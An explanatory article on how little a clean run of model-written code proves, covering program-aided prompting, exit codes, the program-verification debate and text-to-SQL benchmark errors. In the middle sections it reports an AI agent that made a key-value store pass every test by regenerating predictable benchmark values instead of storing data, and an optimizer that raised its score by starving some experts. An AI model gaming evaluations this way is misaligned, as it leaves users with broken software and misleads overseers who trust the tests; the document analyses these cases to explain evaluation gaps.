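# What successful execution of model-written code does and does not certify

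## What a clean run establishes, and what else an answer needs

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer a question that involves calculation in two ways. It can work through the arithmetic in sentences and state a result, or it can write a short program and pass it to an interpreter, the software that runs code in a language such as Python. In the second case, the interpreter does the calculation, and the model only has to specify what to compute.

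People who rely on answers from model-written code often see little more than that the program ran without error. A clean run is an execution that ends without an error signal and yields output of the expected form. It is good evidence about the computation but much weaker evidence that the output answers the question.

### Where the practice comes from

Two research groups gave the practice its standard form in November 2022. In chain-of-thought prompting, the popular method at the time, a language model was shown a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and it wrote its own reasoning in the same style, including the arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, rewrote the worked examples as Python steps and left out the final answers. Suppose Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. Asked how much she has left, the model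 names the quantities and writes the multiplication and subtraction in code, and the Python interpreter calculates the answer, $8.

The gain was large on problems with large numbers. Gao and colleagues took GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, solved 23.1% of these harder problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 61.2% by writing programs. They compared 25 chain-of-thought solutions across the two sets and found nearly the same reasoning in 16, so the errors there probably came from the arithmetic. On the original problems, Codex solved 72.0% when an interpreter ran its Python and 23.2% when it had to predict the output itself.

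Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, divided the labour the same way because errors accumulate when a language model does repeated arithmetic, but not when a Python loop does it. A model that gets each addition right nine times in ten would get a chain of fifty right less than 1% of the time.

Gao and colleagues describe the interpreter as "correct by construction, given the right program", but the program may be wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The program had the wrong values in its variables in 47% of them, the wrong computation in 33%, and both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Neither mistake stops an interpreter. For example, Python can still calculate with a number taken from the wrong row of a table.

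Language models have improved much since Codex, but they still write code for an interpreter to execute. With Anthropic's *code execution tool*, available for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and other models, the model writes a Python file in an isolated container, runs it with a shell command, and gets back the program's printed output, any error messages, and a return code.

An earlier edition of the documentation for Anthropic's code execution tool shows a clean run in full. The user asks for the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Claude writes six lines of Python, which print 5.5 and 2.8722813232690143 with an empty error stream and a return code of 0. Claude then replies that the standard deviation is approximately 2.87.

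That is right if the ten numbers are the whole population. If they are a sample from something larger, the usual figure is 3.03. The formula for a sample divides the sum of squared deviations, 82.5, by nine instead of ten before taking the square root. Claude's program called NumPy, which divides by the full count by default, while many other libraries divide by one less. Python's *statistics* module has a separate function for each. The same request could therefore have produced 3.03, also with return code 0, and the user had not specified which figure they wanted.

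### What counts as success

The return code in that example is an old convention. Nearly every command on a Unix-like system returns a whole number, called its exit status, when it finishes. GNU's *Exit status*, part of the manual for a standard set of command-line tools, defines zero as success and any other value as failure, then lists 14 tools that depart from this rule in some way, including `sort` and `test`.

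Python automatically gives exit status 1 to a program that ends in an exception (Python's term for an error that interrupts execution), as mathspp's *Setting the exit code* shows with a one-line script that divides 1 by 0. Reporting any other problem is up to the programmer. A script that catches the division error, substitutes a zero and carries on will exit with status 0. So will a script that filters a table for "United States" when the table uses "USA", and then reports that there were no sales.

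Some programs pass their problem to a solver, software that searches for the best values of a set of variables under given constraints. The solver returns its own status, such as "optimal", which applies only to the equations it received. It can return "optimal" even when those equations misdescribe the factory or timetable that somebody wanted to improve.

Many systems also check the form of the output, for instance that it is a number or a table with the right columns. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that would pass most such checks. An AI agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but its program merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together. The software therefore paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. Yan and colleagues count this among the silent errors, which made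 up 405 of the 580 zero-scored runs they audited. Their system rejects such a merge before execution and requires an explicit pairing. This check works because it covers the operation as well as the result.

How a system uses the result of a run also matters. *Sci-Mind* (2026), a system for automated mathematical modelling, counts an execution as successful if the program returns valid output. If the run fails, a language model receives the error message, the code and the modelling plan, and writes a corrected version. This repeats until a run succeeds or the retries run out. Including the plan is a sensible precaution against repairs that depart from the original purpose. But the loop can only work on errors that produce a message, and it stops at the first program that runs without one. A clean run after repairs is probably also weaker evidence of correctness than a clean run on the first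 attempt, because the loop discards every version that fails to run.

In *RePro* (2026), a method for rewriting mathematical test problems, one program written by a language model stopped with a "math domain error", which Python raises when, for example, a program asks for the square root of a negative number. Another ran normally but returned a wrong answer, which only a separate verification step caught. How often programs run but give wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), the share of programs that ran but were marked wrong ranged from 0% for one language model to 68% for another, under a strict comparison that also fails some correct programs.

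### The certified claim and the claims beyond it

Stated exactly, a clean run supports this:

> Program P, run on input d in environment E, gave output o on this occasion.

P is the program text itself, which may differ from the language model's description of it in its reply. E, the execution environment, is everything besides the program text and the input that can affect the output, including the interpreter, libraries, operating system, settings and hardware. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the interpreter's variables can persist from one request to the next, so a program may use a value that an earlier program set and that appears nowhere in its own text. The words "on this occasion" are needed because a program that draws random numbers, reads the clock or depends on values left by earlier programs may print something different on another run.

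The claim is a report of a past event. For o to answer what somebody asked, four more things have to be true:

- E carries out the rules of the programming language, so that o is what P should give on d.
- P implements the problem model, that is, the mathematical or statistical description of the problem that the program is supposed to follow.
- The problem model suits the intended question, which is what the person who asked wants to know.
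- d represents the world. The figures are accurate, they are recent enough, and they measure the thing that the question is about.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and the run will look the same. For example, a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. A program that computes its average speed as (30 + 60) / 2 runs cleanly and prints 45. But the first leg takes two hours and the second takes one, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours, an average of 40 km/h.

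The mistake is common. JoVE's *Harmonic Mean*, a teaching page, uses nearly the same trip to explain why the arithmetic mean of the speeds leans toward the larger value. For equal distances, the right average is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/30 + 1/60), which is 40. The Python documentation also cautions that the arithmetic mean, though commonly called "the average", is "only one of many different mathematical averages".

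The output alone does not show which of the four claims failed, because two different mistakes could lead to the same line of Python and the same answer, 45. If the writer took "average speed" to mean the mean of the two speeds, P implements that problem model correctly, but the model does not suit the question. If the writer meant distance over time and typed the wrong formula, the problem model is fine, but P does not implement it.

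A program with the right formula can still give a wrong answer if its input is wrong or the processor miscalculates. Suppose it divides total distance by total time, and somebody has entered 90 km for the second leg by mistake. The program prints about 42.9, and only someone who knows the road has reason to doubt it. The run would also be clean if the processor divided 120 by 3 and got 41.

The answer 45 would be correct for a different trip. If the second leg had been 120 km long, the car would have spent two hours at each speed and covered 180 km in 4 hours, which is 45 km/h. The program and its two input speeds would be the same, but its output would now be correct. The two trips differ only in a distance that the program never reads. Computer scientists have long argued that a program is correct only relative to some description of the problem, and a clean run does not supply that description.

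Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make similar distinctions for software in general. They define the requirement gap as the difference between what people want and what they have written down, and the model gap as the difference between the conditions an evaluation assumes and the world in which the software will operate. Their running example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up produced a version that had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The new version did not store the values. It regenerated them when a test requested them, which worked because the benchmark's values were predictable. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in it, and real users' data would not have been predictable.

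Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which a test suite passes a program that violates a written requirement in a case the tests missed. A formal proof, for example, could close this gap in principle. A clean run alone establishes less than a passing test suite, because it doesn't compare the output with any requirement.

### What a clean run does rule out

A clean run rules out arithmetic slips, as long as the underlying hardware and software work. Preventing those slips was the original purpose of the method, and it is very useful. Computers round most decimal fractions, but they do so by fixed rules, unlike a language model that misplaces a digit in the middle of a long multiplication.

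A clean run also rules out syntax errors. Python parses a whole file before executing any of it, so a missing bracket on the last line prevents the first line from running. This matters less now that language models rarely make such errors. *CodeTD* (2026) attributes about 78% of incorrect code from modern code-writing models to logical errors, where the program runs but does not do what the prompt specified.

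Language models sometimes call a function that does not exist. Python then stops with an error and a nonzero exit status, but only when execution reaches the call. If the average-speed program has a special branch for a car that never moved, and that branch calls an invented function, the program will still run cleanly for every trip in which the car moved. Invented packages can go undetected for a different reason. Krentsel and colleagues note that AI agents routinely call on software packages that do not exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. Once an attacker has registered a name, a system that downloads packages on demand will find a package under that name, and the import will succeed.

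A run covers one input and one path through the program. The harmonic-mean formula gives the right answer for the trip with two equal legs. For the trip with a second leg of 120 km, it still gives 40, but the right answer is 45. Someone who confirmed the first output by hand and then reused the program for the second trip would get a wrong number from a clean run.

For very small problems, one can test every possible input. Krentsel and colleagues use an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and keeps the remainder after division by 256. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and a requirement that fits in one line, so testing every pair can establish whether the circuit adds correctly. That check doesn't cover the circuit's timing or power consumption. Few questions that people bring to a language model are this small, and even for the adder, a single run would check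 only one of the 65,536 pairs.

### The trusted computing base

Of the four further claims, users almost never examine the one about E, and mostly they don't need to. In computer security, the parts of a system that everyone depends on in this way are called the trusted computing base. It consists of the hardware and software that the security of the whole system rests on. Components outside it can misbehave without undoing the protection of everything else, but a bug inside it can undo that protection.

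The term goes back to the computer scientist John Rushby, who used it in 1981 for the core of an operating system and the few processes allowed to break its access rules. The US Department of Defense then made it central to its 1983 criteria for secure computers. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on the component, whether or not it is trustworthy.

Applied to calculations, the trusted computing base consists of the components whose failure could make a wrong result look like a clean run. For an ordinary Python script they are, from the top down:

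- The harness, which is the software that starts the script, collects its output and exit status, and passes them on. If it returned the output of the previous run by mistake, the user would see a perfectly normal success.
- The interpreter, which translates the script into simpler instructions and executes them. In the container that Anthropic's earlier documentation describes, this was Python 3.11.12.
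- The libraries that the script imports, such as NumPy, along with the compiled numerical routines that those libraries call in turn.
- The compilers that turned the source code of the interpreter and the libraries into machine instructions. They finished their work long before the script ran, but a mistake they made is still present in the result.
- The operating system and the container, which provide files, memory, the clock and many basic mathematical functions.
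- The processor, the memory and the storage, with the firmware that controls them.

Claude's six lines for the standard deviation depended on every item in this list. Security engineers try to keep a trusted computing base small enough for people to inspect all of it. A Python script does poorly by that standard, because the operating system alone has millions of lines of code. The execution environment is slightly broader than the trusted computing base because it also includes settings, which can change an output even when no component is faulty.

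Many faults in these layers cause a crash, which makes them noticeable, but the troublesome ones leave the exit status at zero. Methods stronger than running a program also depend on underlying layers being correct. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its written requirements on every input that the proof's assumptions allow, and Krentsel and colleagues cite working systems with such proofs, including the operating-system kernel seL4. They note that the guarantee holds only if the proof system is sound and its own trusted computing base, which includes the small program that checks the proof, is correct.

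## The 1960 radar false alarm and the debate over program correctness

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people who conferred about the threat doubted it because tension between the two countries was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. No counterattack followed. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The first attempt to override the problem failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

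Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this case. He had prepared the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, at a time when the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that programs are correct. Smith asked whether a proof would have prevented the false alarm at Thule and concluded that it would not. Most of his reasons also apply to a run that finishes without errors.

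### Smith's argument

A computer cannot represent every detail of a patient, a road or the sky, so a designer picks a few features and describes the problem in terms of those. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. Its designers had cars in mind, and cyclists sometimes wait a long time because a bicycle contains too little iron.

Such a description is a problem model. The designer uses its terms to write a specification, which states what the program must do, and the program itself, which sets out how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

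If the problem model leaves something out, the program and the specification will probably both leave it out. Suppose the Thule specification had required an alarm whenever strong echoes came from above the horizon in the direction of the Soviet Union. A programmer might have proved that the program did this for every possible pattern of echoes. When the moon rose, the alarm would have sounded, as the proof guaranteed. The mistake was to assume that only missiles produce such echoes, and a proof that takes the specification as given cannot reveal that mistake.

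Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. If they disagree, either could be wrong, and in practice people usually adjust both until they match.

He gave the example of a programmer who wants to factor a number C and specifies that the program must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14. It returns 1 and 14. The program returns 1 and C for every number C, which satisfies the specification but is useless. Requiring that neither number be 1 does not solve the problem, because −1 and −14 would still pass.

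Smith saw some value in verification, because trying to construct a proof forces people to spell out their assumptions, and they often notice omissions as they do. He was more doubtful about simulation. A simulated missile attack is based on somebody's model of an attack, so designers who forgot the moon would probably leave it out of the simulation too. People come to trust most programs by using them in their real setting, but a missile-defence system can't be tested that way without a war.

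### The dispute over proof

In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote that every consequence of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. The quoted words are often left out. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, took the quotation without them from another article, and later printed a letter from the mathematician Richard Dudley pointing out the omission. With the words restored, Hoare's claim depends on the hardware and system software behaving as described. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, which is the only one of the two that deduction can work from.

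De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a different argument against verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof alone is not enough, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. American and Japanese topologists once reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. By contrast, they argued, nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so faulty verifications would survive. De Millo and his co-authors predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

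Because of the paper, funding for program verification fell and students were told to avoid the field, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2021). But the paper's prediction turned out to be wrong. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. A proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, can check all of those lines. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the critics, noted that people in the field had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand.

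Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) calls the progress in automated theorem proving during the summer of 2026 astonishing and suggests that the old economic argument for settling for less than a proof may no longer hold.

Two other objections in the 1979 paper have held up better, because they don't depend on whether anybody reads the proof. One is that requirements start out informal while programs are formal, so the step of translating between them is necessarily informal too. The other is that agreement between a program and a specification is good evidence only if the two were derived independently. This matters when a language model writes both a program and its tests, since a misreading of the question can easily end up in both.

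De Millo and colleagues also argued that engineers make things reliable without proving them perfect, and experience with software has largely supported them. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, recalls that Hoare himself later asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions about large unproved programs had not come true.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made the more radical claim that nobody can verify an executable program in the absolute sense. He argued that mathematicians can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but that a running program is part of a physical machine, whose behaviour people can know only from experience and so with uncertainty.

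Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young, who defended verification, replied that they had never wanted mathematical certainty. They regarded verification as a physical science that aimed to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers. A physical logic gate does not always behave like the mathematical function it implements, but the difference is small enough to ignore for this purpose. They said that denying that mathematics can usefully describe a gate would mean denying that physics is possible.

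Barwise thought they had conceded too much, and that verification could be mathematics and still be about real machines. In all applied mathematics, a theorem about a model tells you something about the thing modelled if the model fits it closely enough. Usually nobody can prove that this condition holds, though there can be very good evidence that it does. Dudley's letter gives the example of a satellite, whose orbit people can predict very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating the model as the thing itself.

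This reply refutes Fetzer's conclusion that verification is impossible, but his point about hardware stands, and every proof is conditional on the hardware working. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, shows how to write that condition into the specification. One proves that either the hardware has failed or the system meets its requirement. If the system then violates the requirement, the hardware must have failed. For computers, it is usually safe to assume that the hardware works. Engineers design processors to match a mathematical description, and Barwise judged models of computers to be better than the average in applied mathematics.

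The world outside the computer is much harder to describe. Barwise wrote that a full model of a computer system might have to cover its users' beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse, and he thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison.

McCarthy rejected the conclusions of both Fetzer and the 1979 paper, but he made nearly the same distinction, using the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. Whether the program clears each aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway is a mathematical question about its text, but safe landings also depend on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying, and every aircraft using the system. A proof of safety has to rely on a theory of all those things, and the theory may be wrong. None of these replies refutes this part of Brian Cantwell Smith's argument.

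### From a proof to a single run

A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, while a run covers only one. McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, compared testing a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". So a clean run leaves open every question about the problem model that a proof does, as well as how the program handles other inputs.

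For example, it would be easy to prove that, rounding aside, the program that averaged two speeds and printed 45 returns (a + b) / 2 for any speeds a and b. But that formula is wrong for a driver who covered equal distances at the two speeds and needs the harmonic mean, and the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. The clean run didn't reveal it either, and it showed what the program does for only one pair of speeds.

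Unlike a proof, a run takes place on a physical machine, so it supplies some of the experience that Fetzer said a proof could not replace, though only for one occasion. It also gives people an output to look at. In Smith's factoring example, the proof succeeded, but the run exposed the mistake because the programmer expected 2 and 7. Someone with no expectation would have seen a program that finished normally and two numbers whose product is 14. People who ask a language model to calculate something often have no such expectation, because they are asking to find out the answer.

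### The requirement, model and evaluation gaps

In 2026, Krentsel and colleagues restated the problem for software written by AI agents and cited Smith as a predecessor. They use six letters, and the table applies these to the database that an AI agent made six times faster.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Intent: what the people responsible want | A database that returns whatever its users saved |
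| *R* | Requirements: the part of the intent that somebody recorded | Rules for saving and fetching values, and a speed goal |
| *W* | The real world in which the software will run | Users with arbitrary data |
| *M* | Environment model: the conditions assumed in the evaluation | A benchmark with predictable data |
| *P* | Implementation: the code and its configuration | The agent's fast version |
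| *E* | Evaluator: whatever accepts or rejects *P* | Correctness tests and a speed measurement |

*E* therefore does not mean the execution environment here, although it did in the statement of what a clean run certifies. *M* is narrower than a problem model in Smith's sense, because it covers the conditions under which the software runs but not the desired behaviour, which is part of *R*.

A developer or an agent revises *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass. This establishes at most that *P* satisfies *R* under *M*, but people need to know whether *P* satisfies *I* in *W*. The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*, and the model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. The evaluation gap, the only one that a sound proof closes, occurs when *E* accepts a program that violates *R* under *M*.

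The agent's version of the key-value store kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could recompute the benchmark's values. The store had both a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that it must keep what its users save, and a model gap, because those values were predictable. Krentsel and colleagues admit that the missing requirement had not occurred to them, and they doubt many people would think to state it.

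They recommend repairing both, because narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow the other. But the repairs would not have worked equally well against this trick. If the values had been unpredictable, the agent's version would probably have failed the existing tests, because it could not have recomputed values it had never stored. Adding a sentence to the requirements would have made no difference until someone tested for it or read the code.

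Either gap can also occur alone. In another of their cases, an optimizer had to balance the load among an AI model's "experts", components that each handle part of the traffic. It improved its score by sending some experts no traffic. The objective omitted the requirement that every expert receive some, but it involved no false assumption about the world. Conversely, a proof that a database survives crashes can rest on the right requirement and still fail because the storage device does not write data when the proof assumes it does.

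In this notation, a clean run shows only that the program satisfied an *R* requiring it to finish without an error and print something of the right form. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that every program satisfies a specification logically equivalent to "true", and that the proof takes one step. Ladkin used this to refute Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible. The refutation is logically valid, but it also shows that verifying a program against a weak specification can establish very little. Programs do crash, so the requirement for a clean run is slightly stronger than "true", but most wrong formulas still meet it.

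### Whether the gaps can be closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. For the model gap, they point to a regress. Showing that *M* leaves out nothing important would require a complete description of *W*, but any such description is another *M*, open to the same doubt. Testing in the real world avoids this regress, but many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and some do not exist yet.

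The requirement gap is hard to close because people can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. They also find out what they want as they go. A company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an AI agent has paid out its first refund of more than a thousand dollars. A system trained to predict people's judgments might match every past judgment and still get a new kind of case wrong.

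The regress is sound, but Barwise's "if" can still have very strong evidence behind it without a proof. Nobody can certify that the equations for a bridge include everything that might make it collapse, either, and people reasonably drive across it anyway. What matters in practice is how much evidence there is for a program's particular assumptions. At Thule, the system had not been running long enough to provide much.

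Ladkin also disputed Smith's premise that every program rests on an approximate model. To judge how well a model matches the world, people need some access to the world apart from the model, and with that access they can sometimes describe the world directly. A count of five eggs in a basket, for example, is exact, unlike a scale model of an aircraft. This argument is convincing for counting and arithmetic but much less so for radar echoes or a patient's response to a drug, and Ladkin accepts that programs for such tasks need approximate models.

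Pure mathematics is the clearest exception, and Smith largely conceded it, because its subject matter is already abstract. Krentsel and colleagues agree that the model gap can effectively disappear when the task is checking a proof within a fixed formal system. The requirement gap can still remain, because someone may translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement. Krentsel and colleagues also allow that both gaps can close for a tightly bounded task such as 8-bit addition.

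Smith's factoring example is pure mathematics, and its specification was wrong twice. Even after somebody rules out 1 and negative numbers, a program could return 28 and ½ for 14. Requiring whole numbers would prevent that, but then no program could satisfy the specification for 13. A better version would ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the input C, or a report that none exist. That probably captures what anyone splitting a number into smaller factors wants. A person still has to judge whether it does, but the specification is short and won't become outdated, and anyone who understands multiplication can check it.

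For a closed question like this, the narrow coverage of a run may not matter either, because somebody who wants the factors of one number doesn't need the program to work for any other. Smith mentions 5,332,114 as a number that one could not factor just by staring at the specification. If a program returns 2 and 2,666,057, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the program found it.

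## Database queries that run and answer a different question

Answers drawn from a company's records can seldom be checked by anything as simple as multiplying two factors. Someone who asks for last month's sales usually has no other way to get the number, and almost any valid query will return a number, whether or not it is the right one.

Relational databases keep records in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property, such as the order's value. People retrieve the data by writing queries in SQL, a language for specifying which rows and columns to use and how to combine them. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in everyday language into a SQL query.

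### From a question to a query

A large database doesn't fit into a language model's input, so a text-to-SQL system gives the model the question, the schema (a description of the tables and columns), and often a few sample values. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who owns the most popular post on a forum. The posts table identifies owners only by ID number, so the query has to join it to the users table, pairing each post with the user whose ID matches. No column records popularity, so the query picks the post with the most views. The database returns the name "sharpie", but the correct answer might be different if the person asking meant the post with the most upvotes.

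The system runs its draft queries and feeds the results back to the model. If a query fails, the model gets the error message. If the result is empty or a count of zero, the model gets a warning that the filters may be too strict, for instance because the database stores the number 40 as "0040". Otherwise, it gets the first few rows and decides whether to continue. This catches many mistakes, but when the true answer is zero, the warning pushes the model to change a correct query. A wrong but plausible total triggers no warning.

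### A join that counts an order twice

Suppose a bookshop has two orders, worth 100 and 50. The first contains two books and the second contains one. The owner asks for the total value of the orders that contain a book. The `orders` table doesn't show what is in each order, so the query joins it to a table of items:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.value)
FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
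WHERE items.category = 'book'
```

`SELECT` specifies the output, `SUM` adds up a column, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition. The join produces one row for each matching pair of order and item:

| Order | Value | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Atlas |
| 1 | 100 | Novel |
| 2 | 50 | Cookbook |

The database adds 100, 100 and 50 and returns 250, but the orders are worth 150. The query is valid and the addition is correct, so the database reports no error.

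A correct query would find which orders include book items and add each order's value once. `SUM(DISTINCT orders.value)` also gives 150, but only because the two orders have different values. `DISTINCT` drops repeated values before the addition, so if both orders were worth 100, the query would return 100 instead of 200.

*Time to Move on* (2026), a critique of how SQL handles missing values and duplicates, gives a similar example in which a $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone comes out as $2,000. It describes such mistakes as "easy to make and hard to spot". A shop owner with two orders would notice the error, but one with 200,000 orders might mistake a total that is two-thirds too high for strong sales.

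### How execution accuracy works

Benchmarks for text-to-SQL pair each question with a test database and a reference query, which a human annotator wrote. The output of that query is the reference answer. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which a system's query returns the same result. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, define the test for a generated query P, a reference query Q and a test database D essentially as follows:

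> EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same rows, and 0 otherwise.

Comparing a query's results with a reference answer is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because the same request can be written in SQL in many ways. It also catches mistakes in queries that run without error. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that checks table and column names against the live database. This reduced the number of queries that failed to run to 13, but another 174 ran without error and did not return the reference answer. An estimated 60–70% of those 174 grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level.

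But the test uses only one database. If every order in it had one item, the faulty bookshop query would return the right total and pass. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees who earn more than 50,000 but omits that condition. It passes if all the relevant employees in the test data happen to earn more than that. Sparse data causes the same problem, because many wrong queries return the same empty table as the correct one.

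Klopfenstein and colleagues searched for databases on which a model's query and the reference query return different results. Their tool translates both queries into logical constraints, then uses a solver to look for such a database with at most five rows per table. They applied it to ten systems on BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The top-scoring system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 of its queries matched the reference query's result on the test database but not on another database.

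Most of those 207 queries were probably not wrong, though. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a sample of 50 and judged the system's query to be wrong in only 26%. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the original test but differed from the reference query outside that test. The reference query was wrong in 31 of these, and the systems' queries were wrong in two.

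One faulty reference query looks for the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a blood test. It should exclude the results "-" and "+-", but the annotator wrote the equivalent of 'not "-" or "+-"', which makes sense in English. The database treats "+-" as a separate condition and evaluates it as false, so the query excludes only "-". It still returned the same birth date as a correct query, 28 August 1989, because the test data contained no case where the difference mattered.

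### Errors in the reference answers

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited the reference queries in two benchmarks. They examined the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD, and the 121 questions in the harder Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries.

An AI agent first examined each question and its reference query, ran small test queries against the database, and wrote a report. Two researchers then independently checked every case the agent had flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. Finally, the team looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier audit. The human check was necessary because the researchers confirmed only 228 of the 274 BIRD questions the agent had flagged.

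Errors were found in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%). The errors fell into four patterns, and some questions had more than one.

| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question's logic | 77 | 37 | A date range ends at the first moment of its last day |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up |
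| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | "K-12", which includes kindergarten, stands for grades 1 to 12 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns |

In four of the Spider reference queries, much as in the bookshop query, a join or similar operation multiplied the rows and nothing removed the duplicates. Another was supposed to summarise the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The annotator put the latitude first in a function that expects the longitude first. Both numbers are valid in either position, so the query ran but searched around a point in north-western Ukraine.

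Other audits have found lower error rates. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random questions from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and found errors in 68, or 34%. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained. Zhou and colleagues estimate error rates of about 37% for the updated set (95% confidence interval 30–43%) and about 27% for the older Spider benchmark. Audits disagree partly because teams differ in what they count as an error. Even the two *SALUS* reviewers initially agreed on only 86% of the questions they labelled.

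Zhou and colleagues sorted 166 confirmed errors into five types, including 134 cases of wrong SQL, 14 ambiguous questions, eight questions that made a false assumption about the data, and three wrong hints supplied by the benchmark. One hint for a question about the racing driver Michael Schumacher named a different driver. The share of SQL errors is probably inflated, because many of the cases came from a search for reference queries that BIRD's maintainers had changed.

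The other seven errors came from inconsistent data. One question asks for the number of new posts on 21 July 2010. The database stores the posts' dates in two tables, but one has more rows than the other, so querying them gives different counts. Both queries run, and both follow from the same interpretation of the question. Rewording the question wouldn't help, because someone has to find out which table, if either, has the right records.

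Wang and colleagues also corrected BIRD, changing 412 of the 1,534 examples with ten graduate students working for 15 days. Some questions referred to information that the database didn't contain, although each had a reference query. The team left a reference query alone if a better one returned the same result on the test database, since scoring depends only on results. Their corrected benchmark still contains some queries that they knew could be improved.

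### Correct queries that lose marks

A system loses marks for a correct answer when the reference query is wrong. To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. In six cases they also added data so that wrong queries would stop matching the correct results. For example, one database stored lap times as text. A query that sorted the text could still find the slowest lap in the original data, so they added an 11-minute lap, which text order places before a 2-minute lap because 1 comes before 2.

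They then tested 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of a system's marks from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, while SFT CodeS-15B's fell from 56% to 52%.

Two questions contributed to both changes. In each, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, so the reference query could count the same thing more than once. On the original version, CHESS was marked wrong on both questions, while SFT CodeS-15B was marked right because it made the same mistake as the annotator. Correcting the reference queries reversed all four marks.

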